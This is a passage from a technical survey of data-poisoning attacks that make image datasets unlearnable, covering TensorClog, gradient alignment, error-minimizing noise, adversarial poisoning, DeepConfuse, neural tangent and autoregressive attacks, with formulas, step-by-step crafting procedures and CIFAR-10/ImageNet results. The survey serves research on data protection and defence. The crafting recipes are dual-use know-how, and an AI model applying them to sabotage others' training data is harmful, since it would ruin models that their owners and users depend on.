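Most of the loss in effectiveness occurs between the first two columns, where the extractor stays frozen and only the attacker's knowledge of it changes. For these attacks, a frozen extractor therefore helps the attacker little unless the attacker has a copy. Ramirez and colleagues likewise report that TensorClog becomes drastically less effective when the attacker lacks some of the five items.

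Training from scratch can, however, be easier to attack than transfer learning with an unknown extractor. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 100% of the time with a known extractor, 10.5% with unknown ones and 44% from scratch. In the from-scratch test, the victim and the attacker's own model were both VGG16s. Gradient Matching, an attack designed for training from scratch, succeeded 26% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 32% on TinyImageNet.

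Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned whether earlier tests really measured transfer learning, because several of them used the same images for the victim's pretraining and later training. When they pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and then trained on CIFAR-10, three of the four attacks they examined had lower success rates than in the attacks' original set-ups. Feature collision fell from 92% to 16%, one backdoor attack from 69% to 25%, and another from 86% to 2%. Convex polytope rose from 88% to 100%.

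Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that attacks designed for transfer learning may be less effective in realistic settings than claimed. But their tests changed the network as well as the overlap between datasets. The original tests of feature collision and the first backdoor attack used variants of AlexNet, an older network. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced these with ResNet-18 and kept the overlapping data, the success rates were 4% and 18%, lower than the 16% and 25% they measured on ResNet-18 with separate data. The other backdoor attack was already meant for training from scratch. So the evidence that separate datasets protect the victim is weak, and the choice of network may explain most of the decline.

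All of these attacks try to change the label the model assigns to one image or to images carrying a trigger. Their results are indirect evidence about TensorClog, because TensorClog has to harm the whole model but can alter every training image.

### TensorClog against a network trained from scratch

In March 2021, Fowl and colleagues published the first comparison to test TensorClog in this harder setting. They considered it the only earlier indiscriminate attack shown to work on modern deep networks, so they compared their own method with it. They rebuilt TensorClog, used it to perturb all of CIFAR-10 within a bound of 8/255, and trained a new ResNet-18 from random weights.

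Accuracy was 93.16% on clean data and 84.24% with TensorClog. As a control, Fowl and colleagues added fixed random noise that changed each pixel by the maximum amount allowed, which gave an accuracy of 90.52%. TensorClog's optimized perturbations therefore lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points more than random noise of the same strength. Fowl and colleagues' own attack, gradient alignment, reduced accuracy to 36.83%.

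A network that starts from random weights and reaches 84% has changed those weights a great deal, so TensorClog did not keep the victim's gradient near zero throughout training, even if it did so at the crafting weights. Adam's rescaling of small gradients cannot explain this, because Fowl and colleagues trained the victim with plain stochastic gradient descent. The victim did have normalisation layers, and its features changed during training.

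The error rate rose from 6.84% to 15.76%, which is 2.3 times the clean rate. Shen and colleagues had reported an error rate 3.72 times as high in their own tests. The two ratios are only roughly comparable because the perturbation limits and training set-ups differ, but they differ in the direction one would expect.

This result is poor for a saboteur but looks better for someone who wants to make a collection of images less valuable. In their June 2021 paper, Fowl and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 images reached 82.30% accuracy, and one trained on a fifth reached 87.90%. By that measure, 50,000 images treated with TensorClog were about as useful for training as between 5,000 and 10,000 clean ones. A competitor with no other source of images would still get a usable classifier.

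### Gradient alignment

TensorClog controls only the length of the gradient, while gradient alignment controls only its direction. Fowl and colleagues adapted gradient alignment from Gradient Matching, replacing the single target image with the whole dataset.

The attacker first trains a network on clean data. They then work out which direction in the space of weights would make that network worse at classifying clean images. For this they use a reverse cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a low probability:

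$$L' = -\log(1 - p_c)$$

This loss is 4.6 when the correct class has a probability of 0.99, but only 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. The gradient of $L'$ over the clean training set is the target gradient, $g_{\text{target}}$.

Flipping the sign of the ordinary loss would have been simpler, but it would probably work less well. With respect to the score of the correct class, the derivative of the ordinary loss is $p_c - 1$ and that of the reverse loss is $p_c$. A trained network gives most training images a $p_c$ near 0.99, so each contributes about −0.01 to the ordinary gradient and 0.99 to the reverse one. The flipped gradient would therefore come mainly from the few images the network gets wrong, while the reverse gradient reflects all the images it gets right.

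Next, the attacker perturbs the images so that ordinary training on them, with their original labels, produces a gradient $g_{\text{poison}}$ in the same direction. The quantity to minimise is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}} \rangle}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

It equals 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. When the victim takes a small step on the poisoned images, the reverse loss on clean images changes by approximately

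$$\Delta L' \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}} \rangle$$

If the angle is less than 90 degrees, $L'$ falls, so the network becomes less likely to classify clean images correctly. The victim notices nothing odd, because the same step lowers the ordinary loss on the poisoned images.

Multiplying $g_{\text{poison}}$ by any positive number leaves $\mathcal{A}$ unchanged. A different learning rate or an optimizer that rescales the whole gradient therefore does not undo the alignment, although both can undo much of what TensorClog achieves. This is probably one reason alignment did so much better from scratch. But the attacker computes the alignment at the weights of one trained network, and the formula does not ensure that it holds at the thousands of other weights the victim passes through during training. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Gradient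 Matching's alignment stayed large during training, which makes the approximation of using one network's weights more credible.

Since the target gradient depends only on clean data, the attacker can compute it once and reuse it. Fowl and colleagues tested whether a company could do this with only part of its collection, as it would have to if users kept uploading new photos. They trained the crafting network on 10% of CIFAR-10 and estimated the target gradient from the same images. The victim's accuracy was 44.09%, compared with 46.66% when they used all the data. With 5% of the data, the attack was much weaker, and the victim's accuracy was 74.64%. Perturbing each image independently worked better than perturbing them together, reducing accuracy to 36.42% with the 10% sample and 59.59% with the 5% sample.

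Alignment lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 65.70% to 37.58% at the usual perturbation bound. It had much less effect in face recognition, where the victim trained a feature extractor on poisoned photographs of celebrities and then identified new people by comparing the features of clean photographs. Accuracy there fell from 91.02% to 85.54%, and doubling the bound lowered it to 61.53%.

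The headline figure of 36.83% also came from a favourable grey-box test, in which Fowl and colleagues knew the victim's architecture and training procedure but not its starting weights or how it would group the images into batches. When they trained five kinds of network with an unrelated, widely used training program, accuracy ended between 48% and 55%. ResNet-18 was at the upper end of that range, at 55.34%, even though they had used a ResNet-18 to craft the poison. Changing the training procedure therefore weakened the attack more than changing the architecture did. The attack was also somewhat unstable. In another grey-box test in the same paper, with the same architecture and bound, the victim's accuracy was 44.82%.

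### How fair is the comparison?

Three months later, Fowl and colleagues published a longer comparison in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. It added error-minimizing noise and two other attacks: DeepConfuse, which trains a second network to generate the perturbations, and adversarial poisoning, which perturbs images until a cleanly trained model misclassifies them. The table shows both comparisons. Every figure is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with perturbations bounded by 8/255.

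| Training data | March 2021 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.16% | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 36.83% | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | not tested | 31.10% |
| Error-minimizing noise | not tested | 19.85% |
| Adversarial poisoning | not tested | 6.25% |

TensorClog comes last among the attacks in both columns, but the June table seems to mix two training procedures, with TensorClog's figure coming from the grey-box one. The clean baseline rose by 1.4 points between the papers, but the results for TensorClog and random noise are identical to two decimal places. Repeated training runs almost never agree that closely, so the June paper very likely copied both numbers from March. The alignment result, however, changed to a value close to the 55.34% of the earlier black-box test.

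If so, the mixture probably overstates how well TensorClog works. Alignment did considerably less damage under the black-box procedure than under the grey-box one, and there is no obvious reason TensorClog would differ.

The re-implementation is a more serious concern. Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that they took TensorClog outside its intended setting, and they describe their version as an attempt at a fair comparison. They gave it the same perturbation bound and crafting procedure as their own method. But their version minimised the gradient at the weights of a fully trained network, and a victim that trains from scratch starts far from those weights. Crafting the poison against many randomly initialised networks, or against networks at several stages of training, might make the attack stronger, but neither comparison tested this.

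A later test makes it unlikely that TensorClog ranked low only because researchers with a rival attack tested it. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), which studies image compression as a defence, measured TensorClog again as one of 12 attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 bound, accuracy fell from 94.68% on clean data to 88.70%, a smaller drop than Fowl and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-100 it fell further, from 77.44% to 57.52%.

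The error rate roughly doubled in both cases, from 5.3% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 (a 6-point drop in accuracy) and from 22.6% to 42.5% on CIFAR-100 (a 20-point drop). It rose by a similar multiple, 2.3, in the March 2021 test. A victim with a hard task and a high initial error rate therefore stands to lose more accuracy. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* describes TensorClog as known to work poorly when the perturbations have to be small, and some of its experiments allow the attack a bound of 26/255, more than three times the usual one. Changes of that size are much easier to see, which is a problem for an attack meant for photos that people still want to share.

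## Which attacks do ruin training from scratch?

Several other attacks reduce a network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to chance or close to it, even when the network is trained from random weights, with changes to the images about as small as TensorClog's. All of them let the victim's training loss fall to almost zero. They differ mainly in how the attacker finds the perturbations, which can take from a few seconds to several days, and in what the attacker needs beforehand.

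### Error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues craft error-minimizing noise by adjusting the perturbations and the weights of a surrogate model in turn, so that both lower the same loss:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, w)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $i$ and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound. In the sample-wise version every image gets its own pattern. On CIFAR-10 the procedure goes like this:

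1. Train the surrogate, a ResNet-18, for 10 updates on the images with their current perturbations.
2. Hold its weights fixed and go through all the images. For each one, take 20 small steps that lower the loss, trimming the perturbation whenever it exceeds the bound.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images. Stop if it is below 1%. Otherwise return to step 1.

Each of the 20 steps uses only the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to the pixels:

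$$x \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a tenth of the bound, so each step moves a colour value up or down by 0.8 on the 0–255 scale. $\Pi_\epsilon$ trims the total change to stay within the bound. This is projected gradient descent, the standard way to compute small perturbations of images.

Huang and colleagues deliberately limit the surrogate to ten updates per round, whereas a single pass over CIFAR-10 usually takes several hundred. Training the surrogate and optimising the noise both lower the same loss, and either could lower it alone. If the surrogate trained freely, it would learn to recognise cats and trucks, and its loss would be low with little help from the noise. With so few updates, the noise has to supply most of the evidence for each label. Crafting takes about 60% as long as a normal training run. If that means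 the 60-pass runs in the paper, there is time for only two or three rounds.

In the class-wise version, the attacker adds the same pattern to every image of a class. Huang and colleagues made each pattern from a fifth of the training images, taking one step per image instead of 20, and stopped once the surrogate's error fell below 10%. This took about a tenth of the computation of a training run. The table shows how well a ResNet-18 did on clean test images after training on images with each kind of noise. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and the last row uses 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a noise bound of 16/255.

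| Dataset | Sample-wise: clean → poisoned | Class-wise: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

Random guessing would score 1% in the last two rows, so a network trained on sample-wise noise still learns something there. (The clean figures for ImageNet differ because the sample-wise test used only a fifth of the images.) Class-wise noise does more damage but is easier to remove. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone can recover the pattern by averaging all the images in a class.

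Giving each class a pattern of random noise can also ruin training, but Huang and colleagues found that it did so only after about 15 passes over the data, so a victim who stopped earlier would still get a good model. Class-wise error-minimizing noise kept accuracy low throughout training. A 16×16 patch of this noise, covering a quarter of each CIFAR-10 image, lowered accuracy to 19% even though its position varied at random, but an 8×8 patch left it at 87%.

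The attacker needs the labels the victim will use and, for sample-wise noise, all the images at once. Class-wise noise requires less. Huang and colleagues made patterns on ImageNet and added them to CIFAR-10, matching classes by appearance, so deer images received the ox pattern and horse images received the zebra pattern. Three network designs ended at around 10% accuracy, although they learned some useful features in the first pass through the data.

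### Small gradients from small errors

Error-minimizing noise also shrinks the training gradient, but it does so by reducing the prediction error. This avoids the difficulty in the two-pixel network described earlier, where a tiny feature still left a large gradient for the weights nearest the pixels. Shrinking that network's error from −0.5 to −0.01 would make every weight's gradient fifty times smaller. The output error is also a factor in every weight's gradient in a deep network, so an error near zero makes all the gradients small. The loss is then small too, whereas it stays high when an attack stalls training.

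All this describes the surrogate at the end of crafting, but a victim that starts from random weights makes large errors on the perturbed images, so its first gradients are normal in size and its weights change a lot. The errors and the gradient vanish only after the victim has learned to predict the labels from the noise. By then, almost nothing in the loss pushes the weights towards recognising the objects.

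### Adversarial poisoning

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a trained network misclassifies it. Researchers had mostly studied such images as attacks on trained networks. In their June 2021 paper, Fowl and colleagues used them as training data and kept the original, correct labels.

The attacker first trains a crafting network on clean data, which took 40 passes for CIFAR-10, and then fixes its weights $w^*$ for good. For each image the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises this network's loss the most:

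$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, w^*)$$

The search takes 250 steps of projected gradient descent with the sign reversed, so that the loss goes up. Because the network never changes, each image's perturbation does not depend on any other image. Fowl and colleagues processed ImageNet in batches of 25,000 without affecting the result. A social media company that receives new pictures every day could perturb each one as it arrives, but it would need a network already trained on clean, labelled pictures of the same kind.

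A second version, the class-targeted attack, assigns each class a wrong class $g(y)$ and moves all its images towards that one:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, g(y);\, w^*)$$

Fowl and colleagues chose each image's target class by moving three places down the list of classes, so the crafting network classified perturbed cats as frogs and perturbed frogs as trucks. They crafted all the poison on a ResNet-18, then trained five kinds of network from scratch on the poisoned images. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

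| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.24% | 94.56% | 94.68% | 94.90% | 92.31% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 52.97% | 40.14% | 41.06% | 42.91% | 33.99% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 28.49% | 23.79% | 23.05% | 20.90% | 20.53% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 10.98% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.03% | 7.25% | 7.08% | 6.22% | 7.15% |

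At the usual bound, nearly every network did worse than random guessing. The design of the crafting network also mattered little. Poison from five designs left a ResNet-18 with 6% to 19% accuracy, so the attacker does not need to know which network the victim will use. The exception was a crafting network that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small perturbations. Poison made with it left the victim with 82% accuracy.

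On ImageNet, class-targeted poison did much more damage than untargeted poison. A ResNet-18 scored 66.56% after clean training, 45.07% after training on untargeted poison with a bound of 4/255, and 3.57% after training on class-targeted poison with the same bound. Doubling the bound lowered the two poisoned scores to 36.63% and 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that, with 1,000 classes, the untargeted search pushes many different kinds of image into the same few wrong classes. The perturbations would then not help a network tell one label from another, so it would learn from the images themselves. The class-targeted attack gives each class its own pattern by fixing the class's target.

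The untargeted attack is also unreliable, because the random starting perturbation affects which wrong class an image ends up in. Some poisoned datasets worked much better than others, and Fowl and colleagues say their tables report one of the better ones. The class-targeted figures are therefore the safer guide to what an attacker could expect.

This instability may help explain why the two groups got different results. Huang and colleagues also perturbed each image to raise the loss, but the network learned almost normally. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the difference to the number of steps, which was 20 for Huang and colleagues and 250 for Fowl and colleagues. More steps did strengthen the attack in Fowl and colleagues' tests, where a ResNet-18 scored 16.53% after 50 steps, 9.87% after 100 and 6.25% after 250. But in the same paper, an older single-step attack lowered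 accuracy to 76.35%, so 20 steps should have done visible harm. Differences in the random starts or other crafting settings probably played a part.

Crafting the CIFAR-10 poison took about six hours on four GPUs, including training the crafting network. An attacker who downloads a trained network and uses a single random start could do it in roughly an eighth of that time.

### Why lowering the loss and raising it both work

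One attack makes training images as easy as possible and adversarial poisoning makes them as hard as possible, yet both ruin the victim. Adversarial poisoning changes the loss of the crafting network, which learned from clean images and whose weights are fixed. The victim starts from random weights and can learn whatever goes with the labels. A ResNet-18 trained on the untargeted poison classified 99.99% of those images correctly, so they were not hard for it. With the perturbations removed, it classified only 6.16% of the same images correctly.

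Like the inner step of error-minimizing noise, the class-targeted attack lowers a loss. Apart from the choice of network, the two formulas differ only in that the class-targeted one uses $g(y)$ in place of $y$. Error-minimizing noise adds features that a network associates with the image's own class, while the class-targeted attack adds features it associates with a different class. In both attacks, images that share a label also share a kind of perturbation, which a new network can use to predict the label.

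Perturbations that only disturb a network do not ruin training. Fowl and colleagues also tried perturbations that distort the features of the network used to craft them, without steering the image towards any class. The victim network still reached 83% accuracy.

Adversarial poisoning tends to push accuracy below chance and error-minimizing noise does not, probably because the two attacks add different kinds of features. The surrogate for error-minimizing noise learns little about real objects, so clean pictures mostly lack the patterns it responds to, and a victim that relies on such patterns performs close to chance. The crafting network for adversarial poisoning does recognise real frogs, so the frog-like features it adds to pictures labelled "cat" resemble those of real frogs. A victim that has been trained on these features only under the label "cat" will tend to classify real frogs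 as cats.

### DeepConfuse

Two further attacks stay closer to the original two-level problem, in which the attacker chooses poison by how badly the victim model performs after training on it. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) wanted to let an organisation release internal data for peer review or academic study without letting recipients train a good model on it. This is the same idea as unlearnable data, which the survey by Li and colleagues dates to the error-minimizing noise of 2021, two years later.

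Their method, DeepConfuse, trains a second network to produce the noise. This generator takes an image and returns a perturbation, and its last layer is built so that the output cannot exceed the bound. Training it consists of 500 trials, each with these steps:

1. Start a classifier from new random weights and train it on images carrying the generator's current noise. Record its weights and the batch of images at every update.
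2. Go back to each recorded point $w_i$ and take one trial update on the perturbed batch, giving weights $w'$.
3. Measure the loss of $w'$ on the clean version of the batch, and change the generator slightly so that this loss rises.

In symbols, with $G$ for the generator and $\xi$ for its weights:

$$w' = w_i - \eta\,\nabla_w L\big(x + G_\xi(x),\, y;\, w_i\big), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \eta_G\,\nabla_\xi L(x,\, y;\, w')$$

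DeepConfuse traces the effect of the noise through one update at a time, at every point of the training run, whereas an exact solution would trace it through the whole run. It repeats this for hundreds of runs with different starting weights. Updating the classifier and the generator in strict alternation did not converge, so the classifier finishes its run before the generator changes. A memory-saving variant updates a copy of the generator during the run and swaps it in at the end.

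On CIFAR-10, with a bound of about 8/255, the noise lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy from 77.28% to 28.77%. On a two-class task, distinguishing bulbuls (a type of bird) from jellyfish, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On MNIST it fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, though the bound there was nearly ten times as large. The MNIST noise also worked against random forests and support vector machines, which are not neural networks.

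Fowl and colleagues estimate that training the generator takes five to seven days on one graphics processor, even for simple datasets. Once trained, however, the generator can perturb a new image in a single pass without the image's label.

### Neural tangent generalization attacks

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, avoid simulating the victim by using a formula for how very wide networks train. The theory behind it shows that as layers grow wider, gradient descent on a squared-error loss becomes predictable from a table of similarities between images, called the neural tangent kernel. In the limit of infinite width, the average prediction of such networks for a set of test images after training time $t$ is

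$$f_t = K_{\text{test,train}}\; K_{\text{train}}^{-1}\,\big(I - e^{-\eta K_{\text{train}}\,t}\big)\, Y$$

where $Y$ holds the training labels, $K_{\text{train}}$ the similarities among the training images, and $K_{\text{test,train}}$ those between test and training images. With one training image $x$ and its label $y$, the prediction for a test image $x'$ becomes

$$f_t(x') = \frac{k(x',x)}{k(x,x)}\,\big(1-e^{-\eta\,k(x,x)\,t}\big)\,y$$

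The bracket grows from 0 to 1 during training, and the training label contributes to the test image's prediction in proportion to the similarity between the training and test images. An attacker can spoil the prediction by altering $x$ to make it less similar to other images of its class and more similar to images of other classes. The formula contains no weights, so the attacker can directly compute how each pixel affects the loss on held-out clean images. Yuan and Wu improve the perturbations in ten steps.

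Inverting $K_{\text{train}}$ takes the most computation because the matrix has a row and a column for every training image. Yuan and Wu kept 42,500 CIFAR-10 images for training, which would give 1.8 billion entries, so they split the images into blocks of 4,000 and treated each block separately. The attacker also has to choose $t$. Against a convolutional network that scored 78.12% on clean data, the best choice lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 40.52%. Poison designed for infinitely long training, far longer than real victims train, lowered it only to 65.59%.

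Yuan and Wu report that their attack beat DeepConfuse, which left the same network with 44.84% accuracy. The gap was larger on bulbuls and jellyfish, where accuracy was 77% under their attack and 93% under DeepConfuse. But Feng and colleagues, who proposed DeepConfuse, had measured 54.2% on those two classes with the same bound. On MNIST, they measured 0.25%, while Yuan and Wu measured 46.21%. Both sets of results could be correct, because Yuan and Wu trained the victim networks differently, using squared error and early stopping. Still, DeepConfuse, like TensorClog, did less damage when the proposers of a rival method tested it.

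Five years on, the ranking of adversarial poisoning and the neural tangent attack is still unsettled. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, review the later literature and find that Yu and colleagues rated adversarial poisoning higher, while Fu and colleagues' results point the other way. They also ran their own comparison, but they started from a pretrained ResNet-50, so it does not settle the matter for training from scratch. They cite a measurement in which neural tangent poison took 5.2 hours to craft, against about half an hour for adversarial poison under the same conditions. They still credit the neural tangent attack with being designed for cases where the attacker knows nothing about the victim's network.

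### Noise made without a deep network

If a perturbation only has to predict the label and be easy to learn, the attacker may not need a neural network to find one. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues generate theirs with an autoregressive process, a rule that makes each new number a fixed combination of the numbers before it. For example, the rule "twice the last number minus the one before" continues 1, 3 with 5, 7 and 9, while "the average of the last two" continues it with 2 and 2.5.

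For images, the rule works inside a 3×3 window. The attacker fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, computes the bottom-right value of the window from the other eight, and slides the window along until the noise covers the image. The attacker then cuts off the random edge and scales the noise to the permitted magnitude. Each class has its own set of eight coefficients for each colour channel. To keep the classes distinct, a random search discards any rule whose patterns resemble those of an earlier rule. The random edge differs from image to image, so no two images carry the same noise, and averaging the images in a class does not reveal the noise.

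A convolutional network can easily detect such rules because its basic operation is to multiply neighbouring pixels by fixed weights and add the results. For example, the weights −1, 2 and −1 applied to 1, 3, 5 give −1 + 6 − 5 = 0, and they give zero everywhere in a sequence that follows the first rule. They give −1 + 6 − 2 = 3 when applied to 1, 3, 2, which comes from the second rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this fact to set by hand the weights of a three-layer network that identifies every class of noise perfectly.

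The attacker needs only the labels to craft the perturbations, with no training data, surrogate or graphics processor. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same ten sets of rules on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a third ten-class dataset. They limit the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image with colours on a scale from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes is 1. This is a typical change of 4.6 on the 0–255 scale, although single pixels can change by more than 8.

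*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* does use a surrogate, but the simplest one possible. It is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. The attacker trains it on the clean images and then takes 30 steps to find, for each image, a pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$0.9\; L\big(\delta,\, y\big) \;+\; 0.1\; D\big(x-\delta\big)$$

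The first term is small when the classifier assigns the pattern $\delta$ alone to the image's class. $D$ measures how far its prediction for $x-\delta$ is from giving every class the same probability. The attacker then publishes $x-\delta$. For a linear classifier, the scores of $x-\delta$ equal the scores of $x$ minus the scores of $\delta$. Subtracting a "cat" pattern from a cat image therefore cancels the classifier's evidence for "cat" and leaves the inverted pattern as a new clue to the label.

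The poison works on deep networks even though the surrogate has almost no layers. Five network designs trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached accuracies between 12.77% and 20.32%. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on 100 ImageNet classes. The poison was least effective on SVHN, where one network kept 28.48% accuracy.

### How the methods compare

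*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also tests most of these attacks under one protocol. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 100 passes over each poisoned version of CIFAR-10, with random flips and crops, and measured how long each attack took to craft. Training on clean data gave 91.45% accuracy. The table includes two more methods from this comparison. Self-ensemble protection refines adversarial poisoning by crafting against several snapshots of a network saved during clean training. Synthetic perturbations are random, blocky patterns that the attacker draws separately for each class.

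| Attack | What the attacker does | Surrogate | Crafting time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | Lowers the surrogate's loss | Deep network, trained alongside the noise | 28 minutes | 24.82% |
| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted | Steers images to a wrong class | Deep network, trained on clean data | 11 hours | 19.11% |
| Self-ensemble protection | Refines adversarial poisoning | Snapshots of a deep network | 7.4 hours | 8.94% |
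| Neural tangent attack | Raises the predicted loss on clean images | Formula for infinitely wide networks | not measured | 30.22% |
| DeepConfuse | Raises the loss on clean images after each update | Deep classifier and noise generator | not measured | not tested |
| Autoregressive noise | Applies a rule for each class | None | 4.2 hours | 17.57% |
| Synthetic perturbations | Draws a random pattern for each class | None | 2.5 seconds | 23.92% |
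| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | Cancels and replaces linear evidence | Linear classifier | 41 seconds | 12.87% |

The test comes from the paper that introduced the last method, but it used the rival methods' published code or, for the neural tangent attack, published data. The noise limits differed slightly. Autoregressive noise and synthetic perturbations were bounded in overall size, while the other attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255.

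The ranking of these attacks is less certain than the table's precise figures suggest. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, class-targeted adversarial poisoning left a ResNet-18 with 7.25% accuracy, far below the 19.93% that Huang and colleagues reported for sample-wise error-minimizing noise. In the table, the gap is under six points. Without flips and crops the order reverses, with 35.90% accuracy for adversarial poisoning and 21.43% for error-minimizing noise. Every attack in the table still does far more harm than TensorClog, which left the same kind of network above 84% in both from-scratch comparisons.

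Crafting times vary even more. The 11 hours for adversarial poisoning is far longer than the half hour that Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite, though differences in the number of steps and random starts can explain much of such a gap. Autoregressive noise requires no training but is still slow to generate, probably because the program has to compute the values one after another, and 50,000 images contain about 150 million of them. Li and colleagues list the amount of computation needed to craft unlearnable data as an open problem, especially for large datasets. On CIFAR-10, at least, an attacker can now craft the poison in under a minute without a deep surrogate.

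Whether 8.94% accuracy is better than 12.87% depends on the purpose. A saboteur wants the lowest accuracy possible, but *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* argues that data protection should aim for 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, because a network that does worse than chance must have learned something about the classes. For instance, if it calls nearly every frog a cat, a user with a few clean pictures could notice the swap and relabel the outputs.

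## What does a network learn from the poisoned data?

When a network fits its poisoned training images almost perfectly, the usual explanation is that it has learned to predict their labels from the noise and makes little use of the objects in the pictures.

### The shortcut explanation

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If most training photos of cows show grass, a network may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow without it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, argued that indiscriminate poisoning works by adding shortcuts that are too faint for people to see. This is still a common view. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes existing methods as adding a shortcut feature that takes precedence over the content of the image.

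Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, giving each noise pattern the label of the image it was made for. The classifier fitted 100% of the labels for DeepConfuse, the neural tangent attack, error-minimizing noise and class-targeted adversarial poisoning, and 91.5% for untargeted adversarial poisoning. A linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images fitted only 49.9%. The noise from the first four attacks is linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can sort it without error. This separability isn't automatic, because a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs cannot fit arbitrary labels on 50,000 patterns.

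### Two classes and a faint pattern

A small example shows how invisible noise can be easy to learn. Suppose the training set has only images of cats and dogs, and colour values run from 0 to 1. The attacker draws one random pattern $p$ with a +1 or −1 for each of the 3,072 values in an image. They add $0.03p$ to every cat image and subtract it from every dog image, which is just within the 8/255 bound.

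A linear classifier can detect the pattern by multiplying each value by the matching sign and adding up the results. If $x$ is an image with the average image subtracted, its score is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(x_i \pm 0.03\,p_i) \;=\; \sum_i p_i x_i \;\pm\; 0.03 \times 3072 \;\approx\; \sum_i p_i x_i \;\pm\; 92$$

The remaining sum comes from the picture, and its terms mostly cancel because their signs are random. If values typically differ from the average image by 0.25, the sum is typically about $0.25\sqrt{3072} \approx 14$ in size, positive or negative. Cats score around 92 and dogs around −92, with a spread of 14, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake on the training set. A clean cat has no pattern and scores around 0, so the classifier does no better than chance on it.

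The network learns this pattern quickly. If the weights start at zero, the first update moves them towards the average cat picture minus the average dog picture. Cats appear in many poses and colours, which largely blur together in the average, but the pattern is the same in every picture and keeps its full strength. Once the scores for cats and dogs are far apart, the errors are too small to change the weights much, so the network learns little about ears or tails.

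### Noise made only to be a shortcut

Yu and colleagues also made noise designed only to be easy to separate, which is the synthetic perturbations attack in the comparison above. The noise for each image starts as random numbers near one corner of a high-dimensional cube, with a different corner for each class. The program arranges the numbers in a coarse grid, enlarges each one to an 8×8 block of pixels and reduces the amplitude of the result. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy, compared with 94.69% when trained on clean data.

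The same table lists TensorClog at 48.07%, far below the 84% to 89% it left in the from-scratch tests described earlier. But the table also lists DeepConfuse at 28.77% on a ResNet-18, a figure Feng and colleagues measured on a small convolutional network. Some entries therefore seem to have been measured in the original papers' set-ups, and the TensorClog figure may be one of them.

Yu and colleagues describe linear separability as sufficient for an attack to succeed, but one of their controls contradicts this. When they gave each pixel a separate noise value instead of one shared across a block, the noise was still linearly separable, yet test accuracy stayed high. This is probably because the random crops and flips used in training scramble fine noise but leave large blocks mostly recognisable. To work, a shortcut has to predict the labels and remain recognisable after the victim's training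 procedure has altered the images.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added synthetic noise to the training images of only one of the ten classes. On clean test images, the network was 94.7% accurate for the other nine classes but 2.7% accurate for the poisoned one. It had apparently learned a shortcut, assigning images to the poisoned class if they had the noise and to one of the other classes if they didn't.

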